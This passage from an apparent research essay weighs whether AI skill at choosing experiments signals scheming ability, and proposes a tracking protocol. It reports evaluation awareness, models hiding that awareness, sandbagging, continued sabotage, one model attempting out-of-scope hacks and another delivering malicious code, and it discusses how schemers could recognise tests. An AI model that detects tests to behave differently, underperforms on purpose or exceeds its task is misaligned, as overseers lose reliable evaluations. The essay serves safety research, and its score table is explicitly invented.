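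AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. The companies have since replaced those models, so current ones probably do better.

The toy calculation gives a sense of what these numbers would be worth to a schemer. Assume that the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, and that the schemer misbehaves only when it is at least 10/11 sure of real use. An AUROC of 0.76 is then worth about 0.005, or 1% of the value of perfect information, and an AUROC of 0.89 is worth about 0.09, or 18%. An improvement of 0.13 in AUROC makes the ability roughly 18 times as valuable. (The bell curves are a convenience, and a different shape would change the figures.)

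Details of the method affect the scores. Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately, because a fixed set lowered AUROC by up to 0.08. Which model wrote a real-use transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. About three quarters of the evaluation transcripts were chats, mostly short questions and answers, so the result partly reflects models' ability to recognise exam questions.

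Souly and colleagues tried to remove such clues in the UK AISI case study. They summarised tasks from real coding sessions at their institute, reran them in a simulator, and asked Claude models which of two transcripts came from an evaluation. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models still recognised the evaluation more often when the simulated task was safety research that offered a chance for sabotage. Better simulation can't fully hide a task that rarely comes up in real use. If the same tasks did come up in real use, the models would presumably suspect a test there too, so the evaluation would still represent their behaviour.

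Li and colleagues treat their measurement as an upper bound on awareness, since a model that can't recognise an evaluation when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That is reasonable for a model that only reads, provided it answers honestly, but nobody has checked whether it does. The bound doesn't hold for an agent that can act, because such an agent chooses what to look at next and could learn more than a model sorting a finished transcript, whose contents somebody else has determined. The precursor argument concerns this kind of agent.

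No published benchmark appears to measure that active skill. In the nearest attempt, Järviniemi and colleagues told models to investigate whether a software maintainer was real. That question had no clear right answer, and the researchers scored only the models' conclusions, not their choice of observations. The probing in *Ask the World Before Acting* was not aimed at recognising tests.

### Awareness that models don't mention

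Many developers measure awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. This gives a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In the simulated cyberattack scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. (The question may have prompted a thought that the model hadn't had before.)

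The two measures can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. Recognition of evaluations when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone tracking only the mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling.

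Reading a model's internal activity might avoid the problem, but to test this, researchers need cases where they know whether the model recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues created such cases by training the open model Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign to its answer whenever it believed it was in an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried three kinds of interpretability method without access to the sign's meaning, and none could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

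This is discouraging, though the sign may not mark the kind of awareness that matters most here. Given only a prompt that described it as a model that uses the sign, Qwen added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but to only 0.2% on a test of agents' misalignment. Qwen mostly learned to mark exam questions, so the methods might work better or worse on a model that suspects, during a long task, that its alignment is being tested.

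### What models do with the suspicion

A schemer that recognised a test would behave well in it, but real models don't consistently do this. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. In one episode, however, a model went ahead with a pour after reasoning that it was probably in an evaluation, that the right response might be to refuse, and that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done". In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), the model GLM 5.2 decided that it was in a constructed test of capabilities, which led it to try hacks outside the scope of its task. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of cases that its tool results were fabricated, yet it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%.

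A model that recognises it is being tested can therefore behave better or worse than it would in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. OpenAI found that by the end of one reinforcement learning run, a model's reasoning about how it would be graded had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training or in an alignment test. A model may recognise an alignment test and still misjudge what its graders want.

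Reasoning about grading is relevant to the second of Hubinger and colleagues' conditions, that a system has some idea of what training selects for. They suggested that a system could learn this through training itself or infer it from information in its surroundings. OpenAI's observation isn't evidence for the precursor argument in particular, because it concerns what the model wrote about its grading, not how well it could choose observations to find out whether it was in training.

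### Does the skill add anything?

Models may be able to recognise tests without running an experiment. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked small models to explain why a prompt looked like an evaluation. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned format or artificial-looking details. In models with around 12 billion, this fell to about 60%, and most of the other reasons came from remembering known benchmarks or reasoning about the prompt's purpose. None of these reasons involves an experiment, though a model's written explanation may not match what drives its answer.

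The best reply is that passive clues last only as long as tests are unrealistic. As developers remove the obvious clues, an agent will have to search for the rest to tell whether it is being tested, and its skill at choosing where to look will matter more. That seems right, but it also means that the skill matters most when using it requires actions that overseers can observe.

A broader worry is that all good science involves choosing informative observations, so a high score may be only weak evidence of scheming. Suppose 95% of models that are able to scheme would score high on design skill, and so would 60% of models that aren't. A high score would provide only 0.7 bits of evidence that a model is able to scheme, while a low score would provide 3 bits against. On these numbers, the skill is more useful for reassurance than for warning. But if some capable schemers rely on passive recognition,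 so that only 70% of them score high, a high score would provide 0.2 bits for and a low score 0.4 bits against. The reassurance depends almost entirely on the skill being necessary for scheming, which Singh and Chaudhary's results put in doubt.

Even a perfect measure of scheming ability would leave out whether the model will scheme. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split the risk into three factors:

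P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it does).

Design skill mainly affects the first factor, which can't exceed 1. Once a developer is 90% sure that a model can scheme, further gains in skill can raise that factor by at most a ninth, though they might also raise the third by making the model harder to catch. The second factor doesn't consistently rise with capability. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to continue it. Apollo Research, a safety lab, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and found no evidence that its risk of catastrophic scheming was substantially higher than that of the comparison models.

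Someone who accepts the precursor argument can grant all of this. A scheming model would try to pass tests of what it will do. It would have less reason to hide its ability in a test on a neutral problem, although it might still underperform on purpose if it understood what the score was for.

The first factor also matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm. A developer can make an inability argument, which claims that the model can't scheme, so its misbehaviour will be easy to catch. Balesni and colleagues define the relevant ability as being able to realise that someone with opposing goals has influence over the model, decide to play along, evade them or change their goals, and act on that decision. The argument requires a complete list of the ways a model could cause harm, tests that cover the list and predict behaviour in real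 use, and enough elicitation to show what the model can do at its best. A low score for design skill could support the argument on one item on the list.

Balesni and colleagues expect inability arguments to become harder to make as systems improve, and in 2024 they already described frontier systems as on the verge of the reasoning that scheming requires. Inability arguments are also partly circular. One way to show that a model isn't underperforming on purpose is to show that it can't detect oversight, but tests of this are valid only if the model isn't underperforming on them. A developer that can no longer argue inability has to argue instead that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it schemed, or that safeguards would stop it.

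### What finding would count

To be a useful early sign, design skill has to predict scheming ability better than general capability already does. A simple correlation won't show this. Suppose that across many models, design skill correlates at 0.80 with scheming ability, and general capability correlates at 0.90 with design skill and 0.85 with scheming ability. After adjusting for general capability, the correlation between design skill and scheming ability is

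(0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85) ÷ √[(1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.85²)] = 0.15.

A researcher would need about 340 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. Many models share data and training methods, so even 340 would amount to far fewer independent cases.

Training experiments would be more informative. Researchers could train one copy of a small model to choose better experiments in simulated worlds unrelated to oversight, and train a second copy for just as long to analyse data that somebody else had collected. They would then check that the two copies still matched on general capability. If only the first copy became better at scheming when instructed to try in a contained setting, design skill would have contributed to scheming ability separately from general capability. The result would need to hold for several models, since one pair could differ by chance.

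Researchers can measure the part of scheming that involves recognising a situation without using real monitoring. An agent could be placed in one of two simulated worlds with slightly different rules, where the same action earns 1 in the first and loses 10 in the second. The agent can make a few observations before deciding whether to act, and some of them carry a penalty, as a visible probe would. A control run gives the same agent randomly chosen observations, as Wiemann and colleagues did with the particles in DiscoverPhysics.

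If the agent earned no more with its own observations than with random ones, either its choices were poor or it couldn't use what it learned. Giving the data from both runs to a fixed statistical program would show which. If the precursor argument is right, then among models of similar general capability, those with higher design scores should gain more from choosing their own observations. If they didn't, general capability alone would be as good a warning sign, and developers already measure it.

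## What to track, and what result should prompt action

Developers already measure general capability, so a separate score for design skill is useful only if it would sometimes lead them to act differently, which it won't if the two scores always rise together.

### Does the score add anything to general capability?

CruxBench, which scores a model's questions by how far the answers move a betting market, provides the most direct figure. Dai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between CruxBench scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines over 50 benchmarks into one measure of general capability. If that is right, general capability accounts for 81% of the variation in CruxBench scores (0.90²).

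But the figure comes from only eight models. The usual way to find the uncertainty is to convert the correlation to a scale on which errors are roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90)] = 1.472, with standard error 1 ÷ √(8 − 3) = 0.447.

The 95% interval for the correlation between general capability and experiment-design scores runs from 0.53 to 0.98. General capability would account for 29% of the variation in those scores at the low end, where a separate score would add a lot, and 96% at the high end, where it would be nearly redundant. Narrowing the interval to 0.85–0.93 would take about 85 models, or more if many came from the same few developers.

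The choice of models matters too. They range from GPT-3.5-Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and a wide range of ability tends to raise a correlation. Among the few leading models that a developer cares about, it would probably be lower. Noise has the opposite effect, and CruxBench is noisy: a typical score has a standard error of about 0.003 bits, while the standard deviation among the eight scores is only 0.0023. (All the models faced the same questions, so they share some of this error.)

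In Causal Discovery Bench, however, where agents buy evidence about what causes an outcome, Liu and colleagues found that neither a model's developer nor its tier, such as "flash" or "pro", predicted its results well. One flash model found exactly the right causes in 93% of worlds, more than any pro model tested. In harder worlds it scored 91%, compared with 36% for a pro model from the same family.

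This is weaker evidence against a link than it looks. Tiers are product labels, and a new flash model can be more capable than an old pro model. The scores on the harder worlds correspond to 10 and 4 worlds out of 11, and each model had a different set. GPT-6 Astra, a leading model, scored 100% in another of the paper's tests, as we would expect from its general capability.

A better reason to measure design skill separately is that it may improve in jumps. Of six models that Liu and colleagues tested on the same 15 worlds, two ran about ten controlled experiments per investigation and four ran at most one. A general index could rise smoothly while a model moved from the lower group to the higher one.

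### A proposed tracking protocol

What follows is a proposal, not an established method. The tester writes each task in three versions that share the same likelihoods, prices and budget and differ only in subject:

- **A neutral subject.** A bakery's oven burns the bread because its thermostat reads low or because its timer sticks.
- **Another AI system.** An agent deletes the wrong file because it misread the instruction or because it disregarded it.
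- **The model's own situation.** The model has to find out which of two invented configurations it is running in, for instance whether its search tool returns the newest results first or the most popular.

All three versions have the same best test and the same expected information gain, so a gap between them can't come from harder mathematics. It could still come from background knowledge, which the tester can check by stating the likelihoods in half of the tasks and leaving the model to estimate them in the rest. The third version should avoid real monitoring systems, because a developer doesn't want to give the model practice at recognising them.

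A score of 0 means the model did no better than random choice, and 100 means it matched the best known policy. Each version of the model needs both an unaided score, measured with ordinary prompts, and an elicited score, measured with the best prompts, tools and training the tester can find.

The tester should also report the cost per bit, which is the total spent on experiments and running the model, divided by the total information gained. One model can cost three times as much as another to gain the same information.

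Skilled people should do the neutral and AI versions with the same budget, and their pay should count towards the cost. Without a human baseline, nobody can tell whether a score of 60 is impressive. A commenter on *Numberwang*, a pilot in which models guessed rules about lists of numbers, asked for a proper baseline because the conclusions depend heavily on whether models are already near human level.

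Suppose a test has 200 tasks, each with one version per subject. Scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, and a model's scores on two versions of the same task correlate at 0.5. The difference between the model's averages on two subjects then has a standard error of 30 ÷ √200 = 2.1 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 4. Comparing that difference between two models widens the margin to about 6. A reasonable rule is to ignore gaps below 10 points, since a tester who makes many comparisons will find some smaller ones by chance.

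### Reading an invented set of scores

Suppose three new models have the same general capability, and a line fitted to earlier models predicts that each will score 8 points higher than last year's model on every subject. In each pair, the first number is the unaided score and the second is the elicited score. All the numbers are invented.

| | Neutral subjects | Other AI systems | Own situation | Cost per bit, unaided |
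|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 50 / 66 | 48 / 64 | 47 / 65 | 6 |
| Model A | 58 / 74 | 56 / 72 | 55 / 73 | 4 |
| Model B | 58 / 75 | 71 / 81 | 54 / 72 | 4 |
| Model C | 57 / 74 | 55 / 73 | 36 / 89 | 4 |
| Skilled people | 62 | 60 | – | 9 |

Model A performed exactly as predicted, so its scores add nothing about oversight or scheming to what the developer already knew from the general index. The cost column is still useful because it shows that A obtains slightly less information than people do, but at less than half the cost per bit. A could therefore reasonably make a first pass through routine cases.

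Model B's unaided score on other AI systems is 15 points above the prediction and 11 above the human baseline. This is good news for oversight, and the developer should respond with a trial in which B investigates models with implanted behaviours, where the developer knows the right explanation, before it proposes tests in real cases. With elicitation, B's lead over A shrinks from 15 points to 9, just too small to count under the 10-point rule. B's clear advantage is therefore in unaided use, which matters most to an overseer. A high score doesn't make B trustworthy, because a model that can find the best test can also find one that misses what the model would benefit from hiding.

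Model C is the most worrying. With elicitation, it scores 89 on its own situation, 16 points above the prediction and 15 above its own neutral score. Without elicitation, it scores 21 points below its neutral score. C may avoid investigating itself because its developer trained it to be cautious, or it may be deliberately underperforming. The developer can help distinguish these explanations by changing the stated consequences of a high score, as described earlier. Until the cause is clear, the developer should give little weight to C's good behaviour in tests it might recognise, and should test it more often within real work.

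If only the neutral score beat the prediction, the result wouldn't affect either safety claim, though it could matter for the speed of research. If all the scores stayed low after a serious attempt to elicit the ability, the developer shouldn't rely on the model to design investigations, and the model's low score on its own situation would somewhat support an argument that it can't scheme.

These responses are deliberately modest. Using the more favourable of the earlier invented figures for the link with scheming, a high score multiplies the odds that a model can scheme by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6. That raises a 10% probability to 15%, which is enough to justify further tests but not to cancel a release. Stronger responses would make sense if training experiments like those proposed in the previous section showed a stronger link.

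### The speed of AI research

A third reason to track design skill is that it could leave less time to solve the problems of oversight. AI developers spend much of their computing power on experiments, so a model that chooses better ones could speed up the development of its successors.

The research is already speeding up. The main public evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that since October 2025, the company's models had improved on a broad capability index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to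 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

None of this shows how much of the acceleration came from choosing better experiments. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Choosing an experiment usually isn't one of those tasks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so outsiders can't see whether choosing experiments is one of them.

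The amount of code written is a poor substitute for measuring experiment design, because a team can write code much faster and still run experiments that don't decide between hypotheses. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He still estimates that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

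Forecasting models usually represent research as a combination of labour and computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple version in which the two are equally important:

rate of software progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments).

Training compute also contributes to capabilities, so Cotra reasons that doubling the pace of overall progress through software alone requires software progress to be two to three times as fast. If the computing power for experiments stays the same, labour then has to be four to nine times as productive.

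The formula has no term for the choice of experiments, but it is easy to add one. Suppose better choices make each experiment q times as useful, which has the same effect as multiplying the computing power by q. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes a 6.25-fold increase in labour if q = 1, but only a 3.1-fold increase if q = 2. If researchers had more labour than their computing power could keep busy, extra labour would add nothing, while doubling q would still double the rate. Design skill therefore matters most when computing power is the bottleneck. (A useful experiment in this sense is one that helps improve a model, which isn't quite the same as one that gives many bits.)

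The December 2025 forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, comes closer to including this skill. It has a separate input for "research taste", which covers setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Because this input combines design skill with other abilities, a benchmark score couldn't simply replace it.

### What the companies' thresholds cover

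*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways a company can reach the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's safety policy. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the baseline pace, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Neither depends on any particular skill, such as choosing experiments.

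On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2 didn't meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. The statements are compatible because the filing was about the company's progress, not a single model.

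Outsiders had already questioned the judgement in Anthropic's August risk report that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that it was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, concluded in early November that Anthropic had crossed it.

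Errors this large make a factor of 1.97 indistinguishable from a factor of 2, and the measurement also comes late. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, because a benchmark trend reflects research already done. A developer can measure a model's skill at designing experiments as soon as training ends, before the model has helped with any research, so the score could give earlier warning.

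Nobody has shown that unusually large rises in design skill come before periods of faster progress. A developer could test this by running the protocol on its older models and comparing the results with when its progress sped up. It should also include unreleased models, since according to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

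OpenAI and Google DeepMind have related categories. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked AI self-improvement and listed sandbagging and undermining safeguards as areas for further research. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered machine-learning research and "instrumental reasoning", which concerns whether a model could undermine human control. Neither version had a separate category for choosing experiments, but an evaluator could use a score for it as evidence in several of these categories. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic put three new versions of its policy into effect between late April and early July 2026), so anyone tying an action to a framework should check the current text.

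### Whether to publish the tests

Developers can train AI systems on a benchmark as well as measure them with it. If a simulator produces endless problems and scores every choice of experiment, developers can also use it to train systems to choose experiments.

In the discussion of *Numberwang* in early 2025, one commenter argued that the project was capabilities research and would help cause what it was meant to forecast. Public leaderboards give teams something to boast about and so a reason to improve. One of the experimenters replied that the same argument would rule out measuring any capability, and that without measurement nobody could know which safety measures are needed. The commenter doubted that the argument applied so broadly and wondered whether a benchmark could be designed so that teams couldn't use it to boast.

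Another participant thought that a hard, meaningful benchmark would advance capabilities much more than a clever prompt would. The experimenters had been cautious about improving their prompts but had made all 60 candidate rules available, so on this view they were guarding against the smaller risk. The participant added that the harm from publishing depends on whether the big developers already have equally good tests, which outsiders can't easily find out.

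Preventing a model from reciting memorised answers doesn't solve this problem. Dai et al. and Liu et al. both designed their benchmarks so that a model can't recall the answers, but they published their code, which a developer could use to generate training problems. If this training made a model better at choosing experiments in general, its scores would still be accurate, but the benchmark would have helped create the ability it was meant to warn about.

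There are three main options:

| Release | What others receive | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Generator, tasks, reference answers and scores | Anyone can find errors and test any model | Anyone can train on it |
| Partial | Method, sample tasks and scores, with whole families of worlds held back | Outsiders can check the reasoning, and the hidden worlds show whether training carries over | Outsiders have to trust whoever runs the hidden part |
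| Private | Summary results only, with tasks shared among a few evaluators | Provides the least help with training | Errors can go unnoticed |

Outside checking matters a good deal here. Because Shetty and Braga-Neto could examine the DiscoverPhysics worlds and the marking scheme, they could show that some worlds required a distinction that no available experiment could reveal. Readers of the assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, have to take much of the argument on trust. METR disclosed that the company had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

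For neutral subjects, partial release seems best. Releasing the method and a set of samples would add little to the similar material developers already have from BoxingGym and Causal Discovery Bench. The tester has to hold back entire kinds of world, because anyone with the generator can produce as many new problems as they like. The tester will also need to replace those worlds. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

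Tasks about other AI systems can follow the same rule, since training on them could help with oversight. Tasks about a model's own situation should stay private, but an outside evaluator should be able to inspect them. They should stay private because few people need them and a model trained on them might get better at telling when it is being tested.
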